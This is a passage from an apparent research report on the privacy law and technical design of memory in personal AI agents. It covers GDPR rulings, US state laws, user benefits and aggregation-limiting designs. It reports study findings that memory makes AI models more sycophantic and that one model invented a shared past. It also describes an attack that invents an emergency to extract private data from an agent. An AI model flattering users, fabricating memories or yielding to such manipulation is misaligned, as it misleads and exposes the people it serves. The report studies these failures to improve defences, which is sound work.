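The Spanish guidance illustrates minimisation with an organisation that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. Similarly, an agent booking a meeting could check only whether Ana is free at three, instead of reading a year of her calendar entries.

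Many of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose at the start what an agent could access for each purpose. Others preferred to give agents wider access, because agents work better with more context.

Setting a separate purpose for each task would restrain the company, but it would also make the memory much less useful. The agent couldn't use what it learned about Ana's taste in hotels on her first trip to plan her second. Setting purposes for areas of life, such as travel, shopping and work, would be a reasonable compromise. The agent could then remember a bus route for the next journey, but it would need a further justification for combining the route with the wine and the letter.

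Without new consent, the company would normally have to show that the new use is compatible with the original one. Under the GDPR, compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards. Reusing a user's bus search to plan another journey would easily pass this test. Using it to explain a gap in her employment would probably fail unless she had asked for that.

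An organisation can divide an agent's memory store. The AEPD describes two extremes. In one, everything goes into a single repository and the agent decides what to use. In the other, the organisation separates memory by purpose, case and user. The AEPD also warns that activity logs can undo this separation, because if one language model handles several kinds of work, its logs may collect personal information from all of them.

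The GDPR also requires products to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose. Most of the assistants that Jarin and colleagues examined had memory on by default, so their providers would have to argue that remembering people is part of the basic service.

### Facts that reveal something sensitive indirectly

The GDPR forbids companies from processing special categories of data, such as health data, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. For a consumer product like Ana's agent, the most realistic exception is explicit consent.

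In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded environmental organisation to declare his private interests, including his partner's name. An ethics commission published such declarations online, and he refused to file one. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. It also held that publishing details like this went further than was necessary to prevent corruption.

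The GDPR uses the same wording for health as for sexual orientation, so the reasoning applies to both. If Ana's agent writes "in treatment for alcohol dependence", that note is health data even though she never mentioned treatment. It is less clear whether her requests for the bus, the wine and the letter are health data before the agent infers anything from them.

Two later rulings suggest they could be. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though it is only probable that the buyer will take them. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the protection doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct or whether a company was trying to discover it. So the company couldn't defend itself by showing that Ana had really had a difficult pregnancy, or that it had no interest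 in her drinking.

But the Court didn't say how probable a conclusion has to be. A court is unlikely to classify Ana's request for alcohol-free wine alone as health data. The argument is much stronger for all three requests together, because they suggest treatment far more strongly. A company can't easily follow a rule under which an old note becomes health data because of a letter that arrives two months later.

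Under the 2023 ruling, the restriction also applies to a whole batch of data if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them. Almost every inbox contains something about somebody's health, so connecting one to an agent could require explicit consent, and Ana can't give it on her sister's behalf. Email providers have long stored the same messages, so regulators evidently don't apply the rule this strictly. But an agent that draws conclusions from messages is harder to defend than a service that only stores and delivers them.

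EU rulings made after Brexit don't bind the UK, but the ICO also expects organisations to consider in advance whether an agent might infer sensitive data. If so, they need a legal basis and one of the special exceptions, and they must tell people that it might happen. Or they can use technical measures to restrict such inferences. The ICO thinks explicit consent will be hard to obtain properly unless people have a genuine choice, for instance if the agent works adequately without sensitive data and users can opt in to more personalisation.

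This makes the timing of consent awkward. If the agent waits to ask until it is about to mention treatment to an employer, it will already have processed health data. To comply, it would probably have to ask for permission to draw conclusions about her health when she sets it up, before anyone knows what those conclusions will be.

### Combining data without limit

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook showed him adverts aimed at gay people, although he hadn't mentioned his sexual orientation on his profile. Meta worked out his interests from data on what he did on Facebook and on other websites and apps.

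In *Schrems v. Meta*, case C-446/21 (2024), the Court of Justice held that the principle of data minimisation forbids a social network from targeting advertising by combining and analysing all the personal data it obtains, without limits on time or type of data. It left the Austrian courts to decide how long Meta could reasonably keep the data for that purpose.

Schrems had also mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel. The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people clearly made public themselves, and the Court accepted that his remark might qualify. But it held that the remark didn't entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, such as data from partner websites, to show him adverts.

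The ruling would make it very hard for a company to choose adverts for Ana using everything in her agent's memory. Her blanket consent would not be enough, because data minimisation applies even when people have consented. The company would need to set a time limit and leave out some kinds of data. If it inferred that she was in treatment and showed her adverts for counselling, it would also need a legal exception that allows the use of health data. Even if Ana had spoken publicly about her recovery, that would not permit the company to search her shopping for signs of a relapse.

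The ruling gives less guidance on memory that an agent uses only to help its user. Meta combined Schrems's data for its own benefit, whereas Ana wants her agent to remember things. Data minimisation applies in both cases, so a company would be unwise to assume it can keep everything for ever. But it could reasonably argue that the agent still needs a five-year-old note about a nut allergy to choose restaurants, though not that it still needs a five-year-old bus search.

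### Profiling and automated decisions

Under the GDPR, profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health, finances, interests or behaviour. An agent that infers what its user likes to eat is already profiling them. The company that runs the agent may do this if it has a legal basis, and the user can always object to profiling for direct marketing.

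Stricter rules apply to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a tenant might qualify. Moving a meeting to ten o'clock clearly doesn't, and neither would the AEPD's example of an agent that picks news for employees based on interests they have declared. In its *SCHUFA* ruling (2023), the Court of Justice held that even producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If a letting agency allowed software to reject Ana because of something her agent had revealed, the agency would have to comply with these rules, and Ana could ask for a person to review the decision.

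### Seeing and deleting the agent's conclusions

Ana can demand a copy of her personal data, including opinions about her. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, Ana has a right to see a note in which her agent says she is in treatment.

In 2023 the Court held that a "copy" means a faithful reproduction of all the data. A summary of an agent's memories would therefore not be enough if the company still held the individual entries. ChatGPT's export apparently no longer includes individual memories, but users can formally request what the export leaves out, and the company can provide it another way.

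A more basic gap is that people can ask for the data a company holds, but not for every conclusion its system could later draw from that data. If the agent has stored only records of the bus, the wine and the letter, the company can send Ana those records and nothing more. The agent's model of her therefore includes more than the data she can ask to see.

Correction raises a similar problem. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Loomba and Leong point out that this applies to an assistant's mistaken assumptions. If Ana isn't in treatment, she can have the note corrected. But if the agent had written "possibly in treatment", the company could say the note accurately recorded a guess. So besides labeling its guesses, an agent should delete the ones it has no good reason to keep.

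Ana can also ask the company to erase data it no longer needs, or data it processed only with her consent if she withdraws it. To erase data properly, the company has to know which notes came from which facts, because deleting the letter achieves little if the agent keeps a conclusion drawn from it. The ICO expects errors to become harder to trace as agents use more sources. In its example, a lettings company's agent judges a prospective tenant using incorrect information, and the agent's later inferences make the original error and its effects hard to find. The AEPD says organisations must design an agent's memory from the start so that people can exercise these rights. Jarin and colleagues' audit showed that an assistant can sometimes repeat a fact after the user presses "delete".

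Ana's sister has rights against the company too. A company that gets someone's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, unless doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A provider that kept Muse-style pages on its users' relatives in Europe would have trouble justifying not telling them, because it would have created an organised file on each relative and might well have their email address.

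### An agent on the user's own computer

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household" activities. Without this exemption, someone who wrote their sister's birthday on a kitchen calendar would have to comply with the regulation.

The exemption covers Ana but not the company that serves her. According to its introductory text, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities. If her agent runs in a company's data centre, that company must follow the regulation even when she uses the agent only for family matters.

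If the language model and the memory store are on Ana's own computer and no company receives her data, she is probably exempt from the GDPR. The agent would work much like an address book or a diary, though it could draw far more conclusions. If she is exempt, her sister could not use the GDPR to demand a copy of what the agent had concluded about the divorce.

Few agents are this self-contained. An agent on a home computer often sends text to a remote language model, and it may use online services to send emails or make bookings. The companies that receive personal data this way must follow the GDPR when they handle it.

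The Court of Justice has also interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer put information about her colleagues on a website, including that one of them had injured her foot. The exemption didn't cover this, because anyone on the internet could read it. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner installed a security camera after someone broke his windows. He wasn't exempt either, because the camera also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite.

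Ana would therefore risk losing the exemption if her agent published information about her sister or recorded strangers in the street through smart glasses. She would also lose it when she used the agent for work, such as keeping notes on clients. The AEPD excludes domestic use from its guidance but notes that legal duties may arise there too.

Someone who runs an agent at home keeps her data away from companies, but the people she writes about lose their data protection rights against her. That seems acceptable for ordinary family life. It is more troubling if a jealous husband uses a local agent to piece together his wife's movements. She would then have to rely on other laws, such as those against stalking.

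### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information wouldn't always count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. This would have made little difference to Ana's memory store, because it is in an account under her name. It might have mattered more for the general lessons that a provider extracts from many users' agents after removing the users' names.

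A leaked draft would also have limited special protection to data that directly reveals something sensitive. That would have undone much of the ruling in C-184/20, but the Commission dropped the idea before publishing the proposal.

In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the existing definition of personal data. They also support letting companies use some sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards. The governments call the package simplification in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), says it often comes at the expense of privacy.

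Nothing has become law yet, because negotiations between the EU institutions can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its position. *Ranking*, by noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, counts more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package. In December 2026 the Swedish employers' federation reported that Parliament had paused its work because its largest party group was divided (Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*). The federation is lobbying for further simplification, but it has no obvious reason to invent a delay.

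### American state laws

If Ana lived in California, the California Consumer Privacy Act would let her see many of her agent's conclusions, because it counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to profile someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour.

In March 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion concluding that people can ask a business for the inferences it has generated about them itself, even if it drew them from public information. The business doesn't have to reveal how its system works, but if it wants to withhold an inference as a trade secret, it must show that the inference is a trade secret. Courts don't have to follow his opinion, though they usually give such opinions considerable weight.

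Bonta distinguished inferences used for a profile from those a business draws for other reasons, such as working out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel. A note about Ana's treatment that the agent keeps in long-term memory looks much more like part of a profile. A conclusion the agent reached while writing one letter and never saved might not be covered.

California's right to deletion is narrower, because it applies to information a business collected from the consumer. Ana could have the information about the bus, the wine and the letter deleted, but the company might argue that it could keep the conclusion it drew from them. She also has a right to correct inaccurate information, so she might be able to get rid of a false conclusion about her health more easily than a true one. She could still tell the company to limit how it uses sensitive information.

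California also requires a company's collection, use and retention of data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purposes. Maryland's newer law, which has applied to companies' processing since April 2026, lets them collect only what is reasonably necessary to provide a specific product or service the customer requested, and sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary. But the law leaves open what counts as the product. A company hardly needs to keep a record of a bus time Ana asked for, but it may need to keep a great deal if she asked for an agent that learns her habits.

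Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, deals most directly with inferences. It covers health information that a company derives from other kinds of information, including through machine learning. If Ana lived in Seattle, the company would need her consent to collect a conclusion about her treatment, unless it needed the conclusion to provide something she had requested. She could demand that the company delete the conclusion itself, and sue if it refused.

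## What does the user gain from being remembered?

Data protection law lets a company keep the data its service needs, so how much an agent may remember depends partly on what its user would lose if it forgot. An agent that remembers could save the user from repeating themselves, fit its answers to their stated preferences, and continue a long task across sessions. It could also protect them from advice that would be fine for most people but dangerous for that user.

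Researchers have found some evidence for each of these benefits, but most of it comes from invented users and language models acting as judges. In a four-month trial with real people, giving an assistant more memory made no measurable difference to their satisfaction.

### Less repetition and better-fitting answers

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 users, each with three preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as putting the main points at the end. The users worked through problems in maths, logic, medicine and general knowledge, one per session, and corrected the assistant whenever it ignored a preference.

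Giving Llama 3.3 a memory cut the average number of corrections per session from 2.98 to 1.96 and raised the share of problems solved from 41.8% to 46.4%. A much smaller model solved slightly fewer problems with a memory than without one, until the researchers trained it to take better notes.

The simulation exaggerates the benefit because its users learned nothing from a correct answer in the wrong style, whereas real people can usually cope with an answer that is longer than they wanted. Mehri and colleagues also had 19 people work with assistants with and without memory for three sessions. On coding problems, the median conversation shrank from 8 turns to 6 with memory and grew from 8 to 10 without it. Participants also became more satisfied with the assistant that remembered. However, they were following preferences adopted for the study, and the whole experiment took about an hour and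 a half. Some said the assistant still did better when they restated a preference.

This benefit doesn't seem to require much personal information. The most successful memory held notes on how to work with the user, such as a preference for seeing several approaches to a problem. Mem0, which tended to store facts from the conversations, reduced corrections less. A note that Ana likes short answers would do very little to reveal that she is in treatment.

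It is harder to say how much repetition a memory saves in ordinary life. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) describes a study that gave 40 people an AI diary companion called Luke for four months. In 1,872 sessions, it found only 62 occasions when users said they were repeating themselves, with phrases such as "as I mentioned before". The count will have missed repetition that users didn't flag, and Luke always had a summary of earlier conversations, which may have prevented some repetition. In sessions where people returned to old topics, those who wrote more tended to be less satisfied. This may be because repeating oneself is annoying, but people may also write more on bad days.

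### Continuity in long tasks

Yang and colleagues' MemJoin test, which measured how often an agent reveals a secret spread over several sessions, also compared how the same small model performed on the same tasks with different amounts of history, including none. Language models again graded its answers.

| What the model received | Answers that refused all or part of the task | Average helpfulness (0 to 3) | Tasks completed |
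|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 53.1% | 0.94 | 12.8% |
| Up to five retrieved records | 5.6% to 10.0% | 1.68 to 1.82 | 13.5% to 20.1% |
| The whole memory store | 2.2% to 9.3% | 1.69 to 1.85 | 15.6% to 20.1% |
| Full transcripts | 3.9% | 1.83 | 18.1% |

The ranges cover the six memory systems tested.

With access to past sessions, the model attempted the tasks far more often, and its answers were nearly twice as helpful. However, Yang and colleagues designed the tasks to rely on past sessions, so a model without history was bound to do poorly. Even with full transcripts, the model met the completion criteria in only 18.1% of cases, about 5 percentage points more than with no history. Some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details, which partly explains why more information didn't help more.

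A refusal may also be the right response. If Ana asks for a message about her next appointment and the agent doesn't know the date, it should ask her, and she could supply it in a few seconds. The no-history test measures how much the information helps the agent, which is more than Ana gains by not having to type it again.

An agent won't always use a fact it has in memory. One of Luke's users said she would relax with the music it had recommended. When the researchers later gave the same model all the earlier conversations, it could name the artists if asked, but its ordinary reply mentioned none of them. Across 72 such moments, the model correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts but worked only 7.9% of those facts into its replies. Newer models are better at this. Given only a summary, GPT-5.5 showed that it remembered the topic in 53.4% of the moments, compared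 with 23.6% for the older model behind Luke.

### Safer advice

The strongest case for a detailed memory is that good general advice can hurt particular people. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. A language model then rated how safe each answer was for a generic user and for a particular person whose circumstances it knew. For highly vulnerable people, such as someone with heavy debts and a chronic illness, ratings of the same answers fell from about 5 out of 7 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

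Assistants give safer answers when they know about the user. *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues, compared answers with and without a user profile in 14,000 high-stakes scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half invented. Across six models, the profile raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. GPT-4o gave the scores, which agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 350.

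The score is partly circular, because a third of it measured how well the answer fitted the user's circumstances and another third measured empathy. A model that has read the user's profile has an advantage on both. Nobody tested the results of following the advice, so the 43% increase in the score can't be read as a 43% reduction in injuries or bad investments.

Some facts helped much more than others. In a sample of 1,000 scenarios, knowing only the user's mental health raised the score from 3.12 to 3.97, while knowing only their gender raised it to 3.33. Deleting only the sensitive data to protect privacy could therefore remove the facts that make advice safer. If Ana's agent knew about her treatment, it could avoid booking her work dinner at a wine tasting.

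But an agent could get these facts without storing them for years. Wu and colleagues also built an agent that asked users for the most important missing details before it answered. It raised safety scores by 31.6% on average, with only 2.7 questions per user. Users also seem to know which facts matter. When Kempermann and colleagues asked people which five facts they would be most likely to mention in a health question, an average of 4.5 were also among the five that professionals considered most relevant. For financial questions, the average was 3.75.

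In practice, neither the user nor the model can be relied on to bring these facts up. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about photographs where the safe answer depended on something the model hadn't been told, such as a nut allergy that would make a dish dangerous. The models answered without asking in 86% to 99% of cases. People may also say less in a real conversation than they predict in a survey.

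Knowing about the user is also not enough for a model to answer safely. In Kempermann and colleagues' study, adding five facts to the question raised scores for highly vulnerable users only from about 3 to almost 4 out of 7. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), models given the user's profile still often failed to answer safely for that user. All these studies gave the facts directly to the model or the judge. A real agent would also have to save the right fact, keep it up to date and retrieve it months later, so its memory would probably help less than a complete profile does.

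### When memory makes answers worse

An agent that stores its user's beliefs may start agreeing with her when it shouldn't. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this in PersistBench with 200 cases, each pairing a question that needed an objective answer with memories of the user's opinions, identity or expertise. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97.8%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%.

Like PersistBench's figures for irrelevant memories, those rates are much higher than users should expect in everyday conversations. Removing the memories substantially reduced flattery. A language model judged the answers, and six people who compared eight of the models ranked them in a similar order to the language model, which supports the ranking more than the exact percentages.

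In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues used real conversations instead. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave models profiles based on those chats and asked for personal advice. A language model checked whether the answers were too agreeable. The profiles increased flattery by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Memory therefore commonly increases flattery, although this is apparently avoidable. For some models, even an artificial conversation unrelated to the user made the advice more agreeable, so a long context may itself cause part of the problem.

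How a system writes its memories also matters. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They then asked a multiple-choice question that someone with that belief would get wrong. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history.

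| What GPT-5.2 received | Moral questions | Science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

Scoring these answers didn't require a judge, because the questions had agreed answers. All three commercial systems did worse than the plain transcript, probably because they saved short extracts of what the user said and lost the assistant's corrections. With Mem0, whether the assistant had supported or challenged the mistake made almost no difference. The effect on moral questions may be partly a misunderstanding, since a model that sees only a note about someone's moral views could think the question is about what that person would do.

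Memory was just as influential when the user was right. On questions the model had first got wrong, memories of the user's correct belief led it to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time for moral questions and 38% to 43% for the others. An agent with a memory defers more to its user's beliefs, which helps the user only when those beliefs are correct.

Outdated facts are another source of error, but these studies cover them in less detail. Bensal and colleagues found that when users admitted a mistake during the conversation, the memory systems mostly picked up the correction. With Mem0, the rate of wrong moral answers fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. But people rarely announce changes so clearly. Ana might move house and never tell her agent that she now uses a different bus stop.

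Agents also bring up old facts at the wrong moment, and Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of irrelevant memories show how this can spoil an answer. Users continued the topic after only 30% of Luke's unprompted reminders. When a reminder clearly interrupted something else, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's own average, but this happened only eight times, too few for a reliable figure. In a replay of the 72 moments when users had referred to an earlier conversation, Luke's model made up details of a shared past in 23.6% of its replies, even though it had been given every earlier conversation.

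### Does the benefit level off?

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega et al., 2020) found that recommender systems, which suggest things such as films, can use less data about each person without making recommendations much worse on average. However, the recommendations worsened more for some people than for others.

Sumida and colleagues' trial is the best recent test with language models. For each session, they randomly gave Luke one of seven kinds of memory. The simplest was a summary of earlier conversations, and the others added selected messages or the complete history. Compared with the summary alone, the complete history raised accuracy on standard memory tests from 19.7% to 70.1% and made the model read 22 times as much text. But average satisfaction with every larger memory was within 0.06 standard deviations of satisfaction with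 the summary alone.

This is good evidence that storing more doesn't necessarily make people more satisfied, but it doesn't show that memory is useless, since every version included the summary. Luke's model rarely used the extra facts, and a better model might have made better use of them. Users also couldn't learn to rely on the fuller version, because the type of memory changed from session to session. The satisfaction results come from 29 people, after the researchers excluded nine who gave nearly the same rating every time and two whose diary entries looked copied or AI-written.

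Other results are similar. In MemJoin, giving the model a system's entire memory store instead of at most five records raised average helpfulness by no more than 0.12 points out of 3, and it increased disclosure. With Mehri and colleagues' simulated users, results improved fastest in the first five sessions. An agent told the three preferences at the start did about as well as one that had learned them over 20 sessions.

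Storing everything can crowd out important facts. A study by In and colleagues simulated 20 people over more than a year and gave each agent limited storage space. What is worth saving depends on the user, since one person might need an agent to remember months of honeymoon plans while another asks about travel only now and then. When the system had perfect information about which sessions were worth saving, skipping the rest helped it keep and use the important facts. The methods tested for predicting this brought only small gains, so a company can't yet rely on software to predict what a user will need.

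Users' average satisfaction can level off while a few remembered facts remain extremely valuable. A note about a penicillin allergy might make no difference to Ana's satisfaction for three years and then prevent a serious mistake. A company that deleted old notes because average ratings didn't fall could easily delete that one. The evidence for keeping fewer ordinary details is much stronger than the evidence for deleting rare facts that affect someone's safety.

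### The missing comparison

None of these studies spent several months comparing a group given an agent with memory to a group given the same agent without it. Sumida and colleagues came closest, but everyone in their trial used a system with some kind of memory, and participants were paid to keep a diary. None of the studies measured how much time memory saves people who use an agent for their own email, travel and shopping, or how many mistakes it prevents. The safety studies assessed the advice but not whether following it left anyone better off.

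The number of people who leave memory on doesn't measure how much they gain from it either, because most assistants switch it on by default. People who leave it on may value it highly or may never have looked at the setting.

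## Which designs limit aggregation, and what does each cost?

A company can limit aggregation before its agent saves anything, while the records are in storage, when the agent retrieves them, or just before it sends an answer. Acting early leaves less for a thief or a court to find, but the agent has to judge facts before anyone knows which ones will matter. If the company acts late, the agent can take account of the task and the recipient, but the whole record already exists. None of the designs tested so far solves the problem without serious drawbacks, though some have much smaller drawbacks than others.

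### Storing less

An agent can save key facts instead of whole conversations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in 500 chat histories and tried to get an agent to reveal them. With Google's Gemma 3 as the model, storing only key facts cut the share of codes revealed from 73% to 29%. The agent's accuracy on ordinary questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%.

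Testing this design with random codes makes it look better than it is. A model summarising a conversation will often drop a string like "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" because it means nothing, but it keeps facts like a weekly appointment. Storing only key facts would remove a lot of clutter from Ana's records, but probably not the slot, the bus, the wine or the letter.

An agent could also ask before saving each fact. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten tests for memory systems, lists this as something a system should do if its user wants it to, but none of the tests measures it yet.

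Warning users before they send a message could help. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, which uses a language model to predict what ChatGPT would remember from a message. The tool is meant to alert the user to anything sensitive and suggest less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers tested the rewordings on only about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewordings less personal than the originals, and two of the researchers thought about nine in ten still got a useful answer. The researchers didn't check whether ChatGPT stopped saving memories.

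The tool would do little for Ana, because a question about which alcohol-free wine goes with fish already contains no personal details and still comes from her account.

### Why checking facts one at a time fails

A filter that checks each fact separately can catch a secret stated outright, but not a conclusion that depends on facts that haven't arrived yet. When Ana asks about the bus, for example, her letter hasn't arrived.

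The company could instead have software reread the whole memory store whenever a record arrives and infer what the store now reveals. But the software would have to draw the sensitive conclusion to prevent it, and in Europe that might itself count as processing health data. It would then have to choose a record to remove, and Ana might need all of them.

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem across several organisations. In its example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about the diagnosis. The survivor tells a chatbot about fearing a relapse and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. Each step is lawful, so anyone who reviewed only one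 would rightly find nothing wrong.

In an experiment, *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) hid clues to 456 designed secrets in long conversations with an assistant. A language model recovered none of the secrets from the most revealing clue alone, but 96% to 99% of them from all the clues together. A filter that checks each clue separately could therefore be right to approve every one and still leave the secrets recoverable. The researchers wrote the clues to work this way, so the result doesn't show how common such secrets are.

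### Expiry dates

An agent whose records expire can combine only clues that arrive within the same retention period. Expiry is one of the few designs that don't require anyone to recognise a sensitive fact.

Many systems that are supposed to forget don't delete anything. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the usual method is to rank unused memories lower in searches, so that they gradually stop appearing in the agent's answers. The memories are still in the store, where the right question can retrieve them and a thief who copied the files would get them all.

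Real deletion has the opposite problem. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* warns that removing the least-used memories can erase facts that are rarely needed but essential, and says that many systems therefore avoid deletion when storage is cheap. A company could keep records of allergies indefinitely and bus searches for a week, but someone would have to decide in advance which kinds of facts matter.

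Summaries can also keep information past its expiry date. If the agent merges a 29-day-old note about a bus into a new paragraph about Ana's week, the paragraph may get a new date and last a month longer than the note. To prevent this, the paragraph would have to expire when its oldest source does.

### Separate compartments

An agent could keep Ana's work, health and shopping data in separate compartments and open only the one each task needs. It would then write to her employer without seeing what she drinks.

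*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild version of this on PersistBench, a test by Pulipaka and colleagues in which irrelevant memories can spoil an answer. A language model sorted each user's memories under headings such as health, finance and employment, and could add its own. On average, the failure rate fell by 8.8 percentage points from 56.2%. Failures to use a helpful memory also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%.

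This improvement had almost no downside, but it was small, probably because the model could still read everything under every heading. Real compartments would hide the other memories completely, which should prevent more leaks but would also hide a nut allergy from an agent booking a work lunch.

Sorting is difficult too, because some facts belong in more than one place. Ana's 3 p.m. slot is part of her work calendar and, if she is in treatment, part of her health record. Hannoon and colleagues found that their method could fail when memories were ambiguous or covered several areas of life.

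*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes disabled people who create their own compartments, using separate accounts and personas to stop an assistant from applying what it knows about their disability to every task. They were more willing to let the assistant bring up something they had told it if the information was relevant to the task and the assistant explained where it came from. A company could build both conditions into an agent.

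### Deleting a fact and everything made from it

When a user deletes a message, the agent may still have a summary of it, a fact extracted from it and a profile entry based on the summary. Chen and colleagues tested this on 50 chat histories. When they deleted only the original message, they could still recover a code they had planted from a summary in about 20% of cases, the same rate as when they deleted nothing. Rewriting, removing or redacting the summaries reduced the rate to zero.

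Existing systems often fail to delete all the copies. *MemLeak* (2026) reports that deletion in Mem0, a widely used memory system, leaves image files and derived facts in place. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) examined Mem0's code and found that it also writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. A-Mem can overwrite a note when a user asks it to forget something, but it never deletes one. In the tests in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), it therefore handled nearly all requests to replace a fact but kept most of the facts that users wanted deleted. Incomplete deletion might also explain some of the facts that Jarin and colleagues recovered from commercial assistants.

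Ameur and colleagues designed Linera, which encrypts each note with a key calculated from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote the note. Destroying the key to one message therefore makes every note based on it unreadable, including copies in old, forgotten backups. The researchers planted 71 secrets in conversations, deleted them, and then tried to recover them as an attacker with all the files and current keys. They recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each record had its own independent key, and none with Linera.

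The disadvantage is that Linera also destroys notes that have nothing to do with the deleted message, if the message happened to be in the model's context at the time. Suppose a user deletes a random share *p* of messages, and the model had *f* messages in its context when it wrote a note. The chance that the note survives is:

(1 − *p*)^*f*

A note is lost if any of the messages it was written from is deleted. If the user deletes 1% of messages, a note written from four messages has about a 96% chance of surviving (0.99⁴), compared with 27% for a note written from 130. The experiments closely matched these figures, with 3.8% of notes destroyed when the model worked from four messages at a time and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. Working from a few messages at a time is the better choice, and the agent also answered questions better that way. The system can rewrite lost notes from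 the remaining messages, but it has to run the model again for each affected session or group of messages.

Even perfect deletion of this kind leaves other messages that point to the same secret. Zhang and colleagues deleted the messages that stated each secret, along with everything derived from them. In a system that stored conversations word for word, this reduced the share of secrets the assistant could answer questions about from 91–95% to 57–60%. But when the researchers gave the same model the surviving clues directly, it could answer 96–99% of the questions, so the secrets were harder to find but could still be inferred.

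To remove a secret, the user has to delete at least one clue from every combination that reveals it. Suppose Ana's bus, wine and letter together reveal her treatment, and so do the bus, the letter and a later question about a support group. Deleting the letter would break both combinations, unlike deleting the wine, which appears only in the first. In Zhang and colleagues' study, each secret had about 16 such combinations, but deleting three well-chosen messages was enough on average, and no secret needed more than five deletions.

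Software was bad at choosing which messages to delete. The researchers had each system search for 20 messages related to the secret and let a language model pick ten to delete. Depending on the system and the model, 39% to 76% of the secrets could still be recovered. The main problem was that the search tended to find messages that resembled the user's request, and many of the clues didn't resemble it. Recovering one kind of secret, for instance, required combining a contract that named a firm, a filing that named its owner, and dinner plans that named the owner's spouse. Searching more widely helped more than deleting all 20 messages from the original search.

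These figures overstate what an outsider would learn, because the model answered multiple-choice questions about each secret, and the questions indicated what to look for. An employer reading Ana's records might not have such hints.

### Giving the agent only what the task needs

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early design that divides the work between two language models. When the user describes a task, such as booking a restaurant, one model reads the user's whole profile and selects the facts the task requires. The other talks to the restaurant and sees only those facts, so nobody there can trick it into revealing the rest.

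The researchers tested AirGapAgent against an attack in which the outsider invents an emergency, such as an alien invasion, to justify asking for private data. With Google's Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent protected 94% of private data when the outsider asked normally, but only 45% under attack. AirGapAgent protected 97%, and the researchers report only a small loss of usefulness. However, the profiles were lists of facts, much tidier than a real inbox, and each conversation was one question and one answer.

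AirGapAgent was also meant to stop outsiders from stealing facts that the task doesn't need. It doesn't stop them from combining the facts they do get, as in the earlier example of a hotel booking that suggested diabetes.

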